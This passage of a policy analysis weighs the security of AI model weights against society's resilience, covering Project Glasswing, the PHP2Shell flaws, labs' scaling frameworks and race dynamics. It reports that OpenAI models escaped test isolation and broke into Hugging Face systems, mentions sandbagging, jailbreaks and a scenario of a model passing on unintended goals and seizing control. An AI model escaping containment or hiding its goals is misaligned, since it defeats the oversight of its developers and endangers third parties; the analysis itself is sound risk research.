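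In the deadline model, restricting access lengthens the wait before attackers get the capability, while the Warp Speed programme shortens the build time, τ. Ee and Kraprayoon in effect claim that these are complements. That is plausible where defenders are far from ready, as at most small utilities, because a few extra months achieve little there unless somebody also speeds up the work. At a company like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in one release, the defences may be ready before the head start ends, and a longer head start would then add less.

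OpenAI chose to give more defenders access. Ee and Kraprayoon describe its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives qualifying organisations different levels of access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with safeguards that vary by level. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration" and proposes to extend it to allied countries over time.

Broader access puts more people to work on defence but also creates more accounts that someone could misuse. If each account has a 0.1% chance per month (an invented figure) of reaching someone who would misuse it, the monthly chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 accounts, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. Misuse of an account is much less dangerous than theft of the weights because OpenAI can close the account, but it must monitor accounts to detect the misuse first.

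The two companies' approaches may be converging. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that it planned to give many more organisations this level of capability for specific defensive tasks. Both approaches depend equally on weight security, because someone who steals the weights can bypass all the companies' access restrictions.

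### The PHP flaws of October 2026

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 that nobody fixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. The small team of maintainers had known about one of them for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). In 2026 the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. The Next Web reported that the researchers who alerted PHP had used OpenAI and Google models in their audits. Perfect security for Mythos would therefore not have prevented the discovery.

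The researchers told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and several months of secret work followed to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. But details leaked a day early, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Chainguard, a software security company, also shipped fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive cited reports of attacks as the justification, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that the early release was a mistake. An early fix protects the company's customers, but attackers can compare it with the old code to work out the flaw.

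Amazon found that attacks had started even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Attempts became much more widespread soon after the fixes came out, and Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports millions of them.

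PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for four versions of the language. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, they could also expose sites built on WordPress, Drupal or Joomla, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

Few of the attempts are known to have succeeded. In the second week, the security commentator Sanabria knew of successful attacks on researchers' decoy servers, but of no real breaches. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account. By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

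The most serious known case was a targeted campaign. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how a suspected Chinese group, with AI assistance, took complete control of 25 servers. The PHP flaws let the group run commands on firewalls but not take full control, so the group combined these flaws with a separate one in Linux. Arghire's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026) reports that two of the machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. These details come from one security company, Dream, which recovered the attackers' tools and logs.

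The October fixes didn't end the danger. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that opened a similar way in. Sites that had installed the October fixes had to act again, and other sites still hadn't installed them.

### What protected websites without a head start?

Whittaker gives much of the credit to the months of private notice. The notice gave the biggest hosts a head start, though most individual website owners had none. A few large hosts run a great many websites, so fixing their servers first protected many people before the public knew about the flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend this strategy of helping those with the greatest reach.

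The flaws were also very hard to exploit. Sanabria thought none of the publicly available attacks worked. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working versions but didn't publish them. The alarm may also have helped, if it persuaded managers to let staff install fixes immediately.

The difficulty of exploitation probably protected sites outside the big hosts more than the private notice did. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable, but those sites had not suffered a wave of attacks either. If private notice were the whole explanation, they should have fared much worse. Some breaches may not have come to light, but mass defacement or extortion would have been hard to miss.

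That isn't much comfort for the future, because the old bugs became dangerous when people got better at exploiting them, and AI is improving that ability. Some of the open-source flaws that maintainers now rate as minor could become dangerous in the same way. PHP's defenders also have little spare capacity. Whittaker says bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

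An embargo on a software flaw works much like weight security on a smaller scale. It keeps the flaw secret while defenders build protections that will still work once the flaw is known. Someone may steal the details or discover them independently, and the embargo helps most if defenders finish before that happens. The largest PHP hosts apparently did, but millions of smaller sites could hardly start until the flaw was public. More months of secrecy wouldn't have helped those sites unless somebody found a way to send them the fix without revealing the flaw.

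### What the episodes imply about λ, μ and τ

Project Glasswing gives almost no evidence about the theft rate, λ. Even if nobody stole the Mythos weights in the eight months from April to early December, any monthly rate up to about 37% would be consistent with that at 95% confidence. A theft might also have gone unnoticed. Independent reviews of a developer's security are much better evidence about λ than a few months without a known theft.

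The project is more informative about μ, the rate at which attackers get the capability by other routes. GLM-5.3's arrival after five months suggests a rate of about 20% a month for criminals who need the weights, slightly above the 12.5% to 17% implied by waits of six to eight months. But if the rate is constant, a single wait of five months is compatible with anything from 0.5% to 74% a month. The wait would also have been somewhat longer for anyone who stole Anthropic's weights before the company announced the model.

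The best evidence concerns the build time, τ, which varies widely even for software. A well-staffed company can fix hundreds of flaws in weeks, but volunteer maintainers had fixed only an eighth of the flaws reported to them after nearly seven months, and installing the fixes takes longer still. So for open-source software as a whole, τ is clearly longer than the five-month head start.

The table shows what this means for the value of security if defenders take 12 months to fix the important flaws and install the patches, they make steady progress, and μ is 20% a month. It uses the earlier formula for partly finished defences to give the expected damage as a share of the worst case. Because the theft rate is so uncertain, the table includes both values from the earlier examples, one for an ordinary level of effort and one for a determined state.

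| Expected damage | λ = 0.9% a month | λ = 12.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| With no change | 63% | 75% |
| With perfect weight security | 62% | 62% |
| With fixes in half the time | 43% | 56% |

Perfect security lowers the damage by 13 points if a state is trying hard to steal the weights and by only about one point otherwise. Faster fixing helps more in both cases. We can't tell from Project Glasswing which case is closer to the truth.

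The results of Project Glasswing also cannot show how many attacks it prevented. Criminals might never have found some of the flaws that maintainers fixed, and other researchers would have found some anyway. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A public release in April might have led to many more attacks, or it might have brought in enough extra defenders to fix the worst flaws sooner.

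The PHP episode has the same limitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was a real emergency or an overreaction. We can't tell from the small number of breaches, because both a successful defence and a weak threat would produce it. Comparing hosts that got the fix early with similar hosts that didn't would help. If both groups suffered about the same number of successful attacks per unpatched server before the second group installed the fix, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws would explain that part of the low breach count.

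 If the hosts without early notice suffered many more breaches, the months of secret preparation would deserve most of the credit.

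## Set the security level that the remaining danger calls for

A developer can tolerate a higher chance of theft if a theft would do less harm. Suppose society is willing to accept an expected loss of $L$ a year from theft of a model's weights, and a theft would cause damage $D$. The expected loss is the probability of theft times the damage, so the highest tolerable probability is

$$p^* = \frac{L}{D}$$

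### The tolerable chance of theft

If society accepts an expected loss of $1 billion a year and a theft would do $100 billion of damage, the tolerable chance of theft is 1% a year. If better preparation then cuts the damage to $10 billion, the tolerable chance rises to 10%. The monthly rate λ could therefore rise from about 0.08% to about 0.9%.

$D$ includes only the harm that the theft adds. If criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model six months later, most of the harm they do after that isn't due to the theft. $L$ is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so we can't measure it. It also has to cover every company with a similar model. To keep the total yearly risk at 1%, ten companies with equally dangerous weights could each run a risk of only about 0.1%, assuming thefts are independent.

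RAND's levels describe which attackers a system should stop but don't give probabilities of theft, so a tenfold cut in damage doesn't by itself show that a developer can drop from, say, SL4 to SL3. The same SL3 system might have a 1% yearly risk of theft if only criminals want the weights and a 30% risk if a leading state makes them a priority (both figures are invented).

Experience can't provide the probabilities either. If no thefts have occurred, the upper limit on the yearly risk, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of company-years observed. Showing that the risk is below 1% would therefore take about 300 company-years without a theft, and showing that it is below 10% would take about 30.

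The damage also depends on who the thief is, and preparation may do a lot against criminals while doing little against a state. A developer should therefore add up the expected losses attacker by attacker, and choose the lowest level at which

$$\sum_i p_i D_i \le L$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attacker $i$ steals the weights at that level and $D_i$ is the damage that attacker would do with them.

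### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, contains something close to this rule. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists Anthropic's plans for each of several dangerous capabilities beside its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

One of these capabilities is helping a well-funded team create a novel chemical or biological weapon, with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4, but adds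 that the level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of safety rules.

Anthropic also mentions SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Developers that had all joined a credible safety regime would not need to protect their weights from one another, so an enforceable agreement could lower the required security level even if security and resilience stayed the same. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic is concerned about individuals and fairly small teams, and recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

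Anthropic asks for an argument about the likelihood of a catastrophe, so resilience ought to count. If every DNA supplier refused dangerous orders, someone with stolen weights would be less likely to succeed, and a developer could make the same argument with weaker security. This is an inference from the text, since Anthropic ties the security level to the attackers and doesn't mention society's defences as a reason to lower it. Measures that limit the damage after an attack would help the argument only if they kept the damage below catastrophic scale.

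Anthropic promises less than it recommends. For novel weapons, it plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and send policymakers proposals for early detection and response. This work builds resilience, but Anthropic doesn't present it as a replacement for SL4. For automated AI research, it plans "moonshot" security research and central logs of all critical development work, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 before it has a model that can automate AI research.

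Anthropic's promises used to be stronger. The company described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that SL4 went from a commitment for future models to a recommendation for the industry, while Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

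Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, was that it rewarded Anthropic for not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

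Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the old commitment, and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. That worry applies to security in particular, since outsiders have placed the company at or just below SL3, a full level short of what it recommends.

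Versions 3.1 to 3.4 adjusted thresholds and reporting rules but kept the split between plans and recommendations. The policy does include conditional commitments for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require itself to make the strong argument, and will delay development if necessary. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall standard.

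Anthropic lowered a requirement earlier, in May 2025, by reasoning about who would do the harm. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question) was more likely to cause this than theft. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, so it is only partly reassuring that few employees could do it.

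### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, explicitly takes resilience into account. It recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability and explains why.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but these people are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
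| Greatly assist cyberattacks | SL2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulate people's beliefs in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | Theft could make it harder for society to adapt, but the weights are only part of what produces the acceleration |
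| Fully automate teams of AI researchers | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach much more dangerous capabilities |

SL2+ is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals or terrorists. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this raised the standard for misuse.

The framework recommends the same security level for models that could help people make weapons and models that could help them carry out cyberattacks, but for nearly opposite reasons. Theft of a weapons model could lead to enormous damage, but Google DeepMind thinks the people who would benefit most are unlikely to be able to steal it. A cyberattack model would attract more capable thieves, but society could do more to limit the harm. The reasoning is the same as in the tolerable-theft rule, but without numbers.

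Both arguments have gaps. People who can't steal weights themselves could still get them if someone more capable stole and published them. For cyber, Google DeepMind cites the "potential" for automated defence. AI has that potential, but open-source maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them in nearly seven months.

Google DeepMind says its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums. It may also go below them if less secure public models have similar abilities, since a thief would then gain little. It thinks its recommendations have limited use to society unless the whole industry follows them.

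OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts capabilities into High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what Critical capability would require.

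In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide quickly how much security its Astra model needed, because the model appeared to have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the new measures included isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had paused some training for two weeks and needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

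OpenAI was responding partly to a danger other than theft. During internal tests, its models had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many of the new controls therefore limit what a model can reach, though encrypting the weights should also hinder thieves.

The Critical threshold probably describes a model more capable at hacking than Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, so the two companies may not disagree as much as their responses suggest. But Astra's abilities do cast doubt on whether SL2+ will remain sufficient for cyber, because developers can rely less on well-protected systems to limit the damage when a model can break into them more easily.

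### Where society's defences enter a risk estimate

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration for the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They estimate the yearly risk as

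$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from each success, $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt.

Safeguards reduce the risk by wasting attackers' time. The developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of the assistant and measures how long this takes. If a novice could use $Q$ harmful answers a day, and getting $r$ of them past the safeguards takes extra time $E(r)$, then

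$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

For example, if a novice would need 20 days with an unguarded model and has to spend another 60 getting around the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success after 80 days, by which time many novices will have given up.

If the weights are stolen, $E(r)$ falls close to zero, because anyone with a copy can easily remove the safeguards. The safety case assumes this won't happen. It claims that the safeguards will stay in place, and part of its evidence is that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. A real developer would have to support that claim with its weight security.

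The imaginary developer's emergency plan also would not work after a theft. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues suppose that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, but the developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. If the model had been stolen, the developer could not restrict access to the copy, so the risk would keep rising.

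Society's defences don't change $E(r)$. Clymer and colleagues explain that these defences lower either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, whether or not the attacker has AI. So they still reduce the risk after a model's weights are stolen. The figures below are invented, and assume 200 attempts a year and damage of $100 billion from each success.

| What the novices have | Average chance of success | Expected loss a year (billion dollars) |
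|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01% | 2 |
| The guarded assistant | 0.02% | 4 |
| A stolen copy without safeguards | 0.5% | 100 |

If a thief published the weights, the expected loss would rise by $96 billion, from $4 billion to $100 billion. If the acceptable expected loss from theft is $1 billion, the tolerable chance of theft is about 1%. If DNA screening cuts every chance of a successful attack to a tenth, a theft adds only $9.6 billion to the expected loss, and the tolerable chance of theft rises to about 10%.

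But the screening might stop mostly novices who lack an unguarded model, because such a model can teach them to disguise their orders. The chance of success might then fall tenfold for novices with no AI or the guarded assistant, but only from 0.5% to 0.45% for those with the stolen copy. A theft would still add nearly $90 billion, and the tolerable chance of theft would barely change. To justify weaker security, defenders have to test their measures against people using an unguarded model.

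Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices who work independently on projects lasting at least two weeks, but omits states, which may be the most likely to steal model weights. Clymer and colleagues also leave open how to handle harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

### Which harms can resilience reduce?

Resilience can probably do the most against **software attacks**. Organisations can install fixes, restore data from backups and run essential equipment by hand. Much of this is slow, so it may reduce damage only modestly at first but a lot eventually.

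Defenders also have many options against **known pathogens**. DNA suppliers can check orders against known sequences, laboratories can prepare tests, and vaccines exist for some of the diseases. Attackers still have to do difficult physical work.

**Novel weapons** are harder to prepare for because screening might miss an unfamiliar sequence and nobody can make a vaccine before the pathogen is known. General measures, such as respirators and the detection of unknown pathogens, would still help.

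**Automated AI research** also makes resilience more difficult. A stolen model that can do the work of AI researchers is dangerous mainly because of what the thief can build with it. Defenders would have to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet and would have less time before each one arrived. Google DeepMind worries about this effect on society's ability to adapt. The thief would still need a lot of computing power, which rules out most criminals but not a leading state.

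**A rival state's strategic gain** is the loss that resilience reduces least. If a state steals a model that puts it ahead in weapons development or AI, there may be no attack to repel or victim to compensate, and patching every hospital's software would not restore the balance of power. The rival's citizens might not consider this a harm, but a government deciding how well to protect its country's models probably would. The loss is much smaller if the rival was only a few months behind, because the theft saves it only those months.

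Suppose a theft would cause $100 billion of damage, split between the five harms as shown in the next table. These figures are also invented.

| Harm | Damage before preparation (billion dollars) | Damage after preparation (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | 50 | 5 |
| Known pathogens | 20 | 4 |
| Novel weapons | 10 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 10 | 10 |
| A rival state's strategic gain | 10 | 10 |
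| Total | 100 | 36 |

Preparation removes 90% of the damage from software attacks and 80% of the damage from known pathogens, but this raises the tolerable chance of theft only from 1% to 2.8%. Even if preparation eliminated the first three harms, the tolerable chance would rise only to 5%.

The required security level may not change. Suppose, for simplicity, that criminals would cause only the first three harms and a state only the last two. A theft by criminals would then cost $80 billion before preparation and $16 billion after it, while a theft by a state would cost $20 billion either way.

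| Security | Yearly chance of theft by criminals | Yearly chance of theft by a state | Expected loss before preparation (billion dollars) | Expected loss after preparation (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1% | 20% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| SL4 | 0.2% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.83 |

With a ceiling of $1 billion, the developer needs SL4 both before and after. Without the last two harms, SL3 would have been enough from the start, because the expected loss from criminals was only $0.8 billion.

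The security requirement stays high where weights could be stolen for automated research or strategic gain, because resilience barely reduces the damage and the likely thieves are the most capable. OpenAI's framework fits this view. According to AI Lab Watch, High capability in biology or cyber triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, while High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

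The argument applies only while a model is at the frontier, since a theft gives away little once others have equally capable models. But if the loss from automated research could reach $100 trillion, a ceiling of $1 billion on expected annual losses would allow a theft risk of at most 0.001% a year. Nobody could show that a real system met that standard, so the developer would have to delay the model or society would have to accept more risk.

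### Errors that make weak security look sufficient

One easy mistake is to count unfinished defences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. But it also lists insecure software and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades. The opportunity to fix these problems doesn't reduce the damage from a theft until the fixes are made.

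A planned defence reduces the damage to expect from a theft if it will be ready while thieves are still using the stolen model. Suppose half of the $100 billion in damage would come in the first year after a theft and half later, and a defence that prevents 90% of the harm will be ready in a year. A theft today would then cost $55 billion, so the tolerable chance of theft is about 1.8%. Someone who assumed the defence was already finished would put the damage at $10 billion and accept a 10% chance.

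An average can hide countries with no protection. If preparation prevents 90% of the damage in countries that account for half of the world's exposure and none elsewhere, the average reduction is 45%. That figure is right only if attackers ignore defences when choosing targets. Extortionists can concentrate on the unprotected half, and total damage may then hardly fall. An engineered virus released in an unprepared country could also spread to prepared ones. Relying on the average also raises a question of fairness, because people in unprotected countries would bear most of a risk that others had decided to accept. The developer should at least calculate the damage separately for the least protected places and assume that attackers will look for them.

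The rule also fails if the same attacker or capability can defeat both protections. Suppose weight security and society's defences each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But a state skilled enough to steal the weights is probably also better than most attackers at getting past society's defences. A model like Astra, which can break into well-protected systems, might help someone steal its own weights and then attack the hospitals and power companies whose patches were supposed to limit the damage. If the two protections always fail together, the chance of losing both is 10% rather than 1%.

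## Find where security and resilience get in each other's way

The calculations so far assume that securing weights doesn't affect society's defences. But security can make resilience harder to build by keeping useful models from defenders, hiding dangers that people need to prepare for, taking up money and attention, and perhaps speeding up the AI race. Some of these conflicts are much better documented than others, and developers and governments can reduce most of them without making the weights less secure.

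### Access for defenders and safety researchers

Each person or machine with access to a model's weights gives a thief another possible way to steal them. A developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 therefore gives fewer staff access, makes them wait for approval before running experiments, and limits how much data can leave the systems holding the weights. These restrictions slow safety research along with other work, because much of that research involves experimenting on the most capable model available.

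Limits on outgoing data especially hinder interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token. A full record would take up two megabytes per token, or two terabytes for a million tokens, which is twice the size of the weight file in the earlier illustration. Sending it over the same one-megabit connection would take about six months, and nobody watching the connection could easily tell the research data from stolen weights.

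Researchers can get round this by sending their program into the isolated network, running it beside the model and taking out only the results. A one-megabyte file of charts would take eight seconds to transfer.

This is a form of hosted access, in which people use a model on machines the developer controls without holding a copy of the weights. Chatbot users have the simplest kind. Outside evaluators need more access to test models for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels, and its more experimental options include white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect a model's internals. On open models, white-box access has been the most useful kind for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), but no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on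 a closed model. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments where someone can run a program without copying what is inside, might make it safe enough to try.

The best-documented harm to defenders comes from Project Glasswing. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* pointed out that the original group given access left out schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford advanced defences. European allies were asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security, and the Trump administration was reportedly opposing Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations. Anthropic expanded the project in June, but many defenders still had no access.

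Anthropic could have guarded the weights while letting every hospital query the model on its servers, so weight security didn't cause these exclusions. The remedy is therefore to give more defenders hosted access and monitor how they use it. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to lead such an effort because the companies' own programmes are too limited. Organisations without access might also move to cloud services run by companies that have it, as Just Security expects. That would protect them sooner but leave many of them dependent on a few large firms.

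### Secrecy and public preparedness

To prepare for a model, society needs to know what the model can do, but it doesn't need a copy of the weights. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries about a growing gap between the models companies use internally and the ones the public can see. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, he imagines a company using an unreleased model to build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its developers didn't intend, it may pass them on. By the time the public sees a successor that could seize control, it is probably too late to intervene. A large gap also concentrates power in a few people and leaves everyone else with less time to understand the technology and react.

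He therefore advises companies not to delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

Mythos is the best real example of the gap. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. In the deadline model, if attackers get the capability at a total rate of 25% a month, starting the defences six weeks late cuts a 37% chance of finishing in time to about 26%. The loss is smaller if secrecy also delays attackers, for instance by preventing distillation.

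Lifland admits that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. He also thinks faster AI research by other developers may be the biggest drawback of public release. He would still have released Mythos soon after training, because he thinks it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Releasing it that early is debatable for cybersecurity reasons, because maintainers had fixed very few of the reported flaws by late May. His argument is stronger for models that companies use to automate AI research, because the danger from those models may grow before anyone outside the company knows about it.

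A developer can describe a model publicly without releasing it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview even though it had no plans to release the model. Outsiders still had to take much of the report on trust. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, concede that managed access makes developers' claims harder to verify. Hosted access for independent evaluators would help them check those claims.

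The timing of disclosure matters too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model publicly. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that thieves can steal a model, and employees can misuse it, while it is still internal. Reporting when internal use begins would give governments and defenders more time to prepare. The report could describe the kinds of attack the model makes possible but leave out unfixed flaws.

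### Does restriction divert attention from repairs?

Governments have limited money and political effort, so restricting models could come at the expense of fixing what those models might attack. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors "may divert political and financial resources away" from patching and better infrastructure. It contrasts the administration's export controls on Anthropic's models with the same administration's proposal to cut $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University similarly say that the government cut CISA's resources and reassigned some of its powers, and that AI companies took over work the government should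 lead.

The restrictions and the cuts both happened, or the administration at least proposed them, but the claim that the restrictions led to the cuts is conjecture. An administration could want a smaller CISA for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither article shows money moving from repairs to restrictions. Project Glasswing is some evidence against the claim, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and paid for defensive work in the same announcement. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and its complaint is mostly about who may use a model. Companies pay for most of the security around their own weights, so that spending takes little from public budgets.

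Restriction could also do harm by making preparation seem less urgent. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which in their view hid the country's lack of preparation instead of fixing it. A water utility that sees no AI-assisted attacks has less reason to replace its equipment, just as someone who sees no infections has less reason to get vaccinated.

The wave of deaths in China was real, but nobody has yet observed the same pattern with AI. The analogy is also imperfect, because criminals keep attacking hospitals and utilities with older tools, so the danger never disappears from view the way the virus did in China. Organisations are also slow to fix even the flaws that criminals are already exploiting, so making the danger less visible might not change their behaviour much.

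In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's old security commitments led the company to concentrate on a handful of measures, especially caps on outgoing data. He worries that this "may have caused us to underinvest" in what he calls the unsexy side of security, meaning many small improvements that protect against all sorts of threats. This is better evidence than the Stimson Center's because Karnofsky saw the concentration first-hand, but he only suspects the neglect. He also credits the policy with building up Anthropic's security capacity faster, and considers the caps a fairly good bet.

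His worry is that one kind of security will crowd out another, so it isn't evidence that guarding weights takes effort away from hospitals or DNA screening. But it suggests that a developer should pay outsiders to attack the whole company, not only the systems that hold the weights. A sensible precaution for governments is to attach a repair plan to every restriction. The plan would name the defences to finish before the restriction lapses, who will finish them and how they will be funded.

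### Could better security speed up the race?

Winning an AI race isn't worth much if rivals can easily steal the winning model, and losing isn't so bad either. Better security lets the winner keep its lead, which gives everyone more reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of theft is a reason not to race, since a theft could wipe out much of a leader's advantage. It acknowledges that developers might improve their security enough to prevent this.

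There is no direct evidence that security has sped up any developer, but a model gives an idea of how large the effect could be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It follows them through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. One number sets how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning. Gan doesn't discuss weight theft, but better security would plausibly raise that number.

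| How much a head start counts | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds against a rival | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | × 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | × 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | × 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the baseline so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. But the figures show that companies may respond strongly, since society gets about 11 fewer months to prepare in the second row than in the first.

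Gan also finds that if every company published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none could get ahead. This doesn't show that leaky companies are safer, because the only catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI. The model leaves out what terrorists or a hostile state might do with stolen weights, and it also leaves out foreign rivals.

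The deadline model shows how much acceleration would cancel the benefit of security. Suppose perfect security removes the theft rate λ, but the race then produces the dangerous model $\rho$ months earlier. If the defences still finish on the same date, they now need $\tau+\rho$ months from the day the weights exist. The chance of safety is unchanged when

$$\mu(\tau+\rho) = (\lambda+\mu)\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda\tau}{\mu}.$$

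With a build time of 12 months and a μ of 12.5% a month, if a determined state raises λ to 12.5% as well, the race would have to bring the model forward by a full year to cancel the benefit. If λ is only 0.9%, bringing it forward by less than a month would cancel the benefit. But when theft is that unlikely, everyone already expects the winner to keep its lead, so removing the remaining risk should hardly affect the race.

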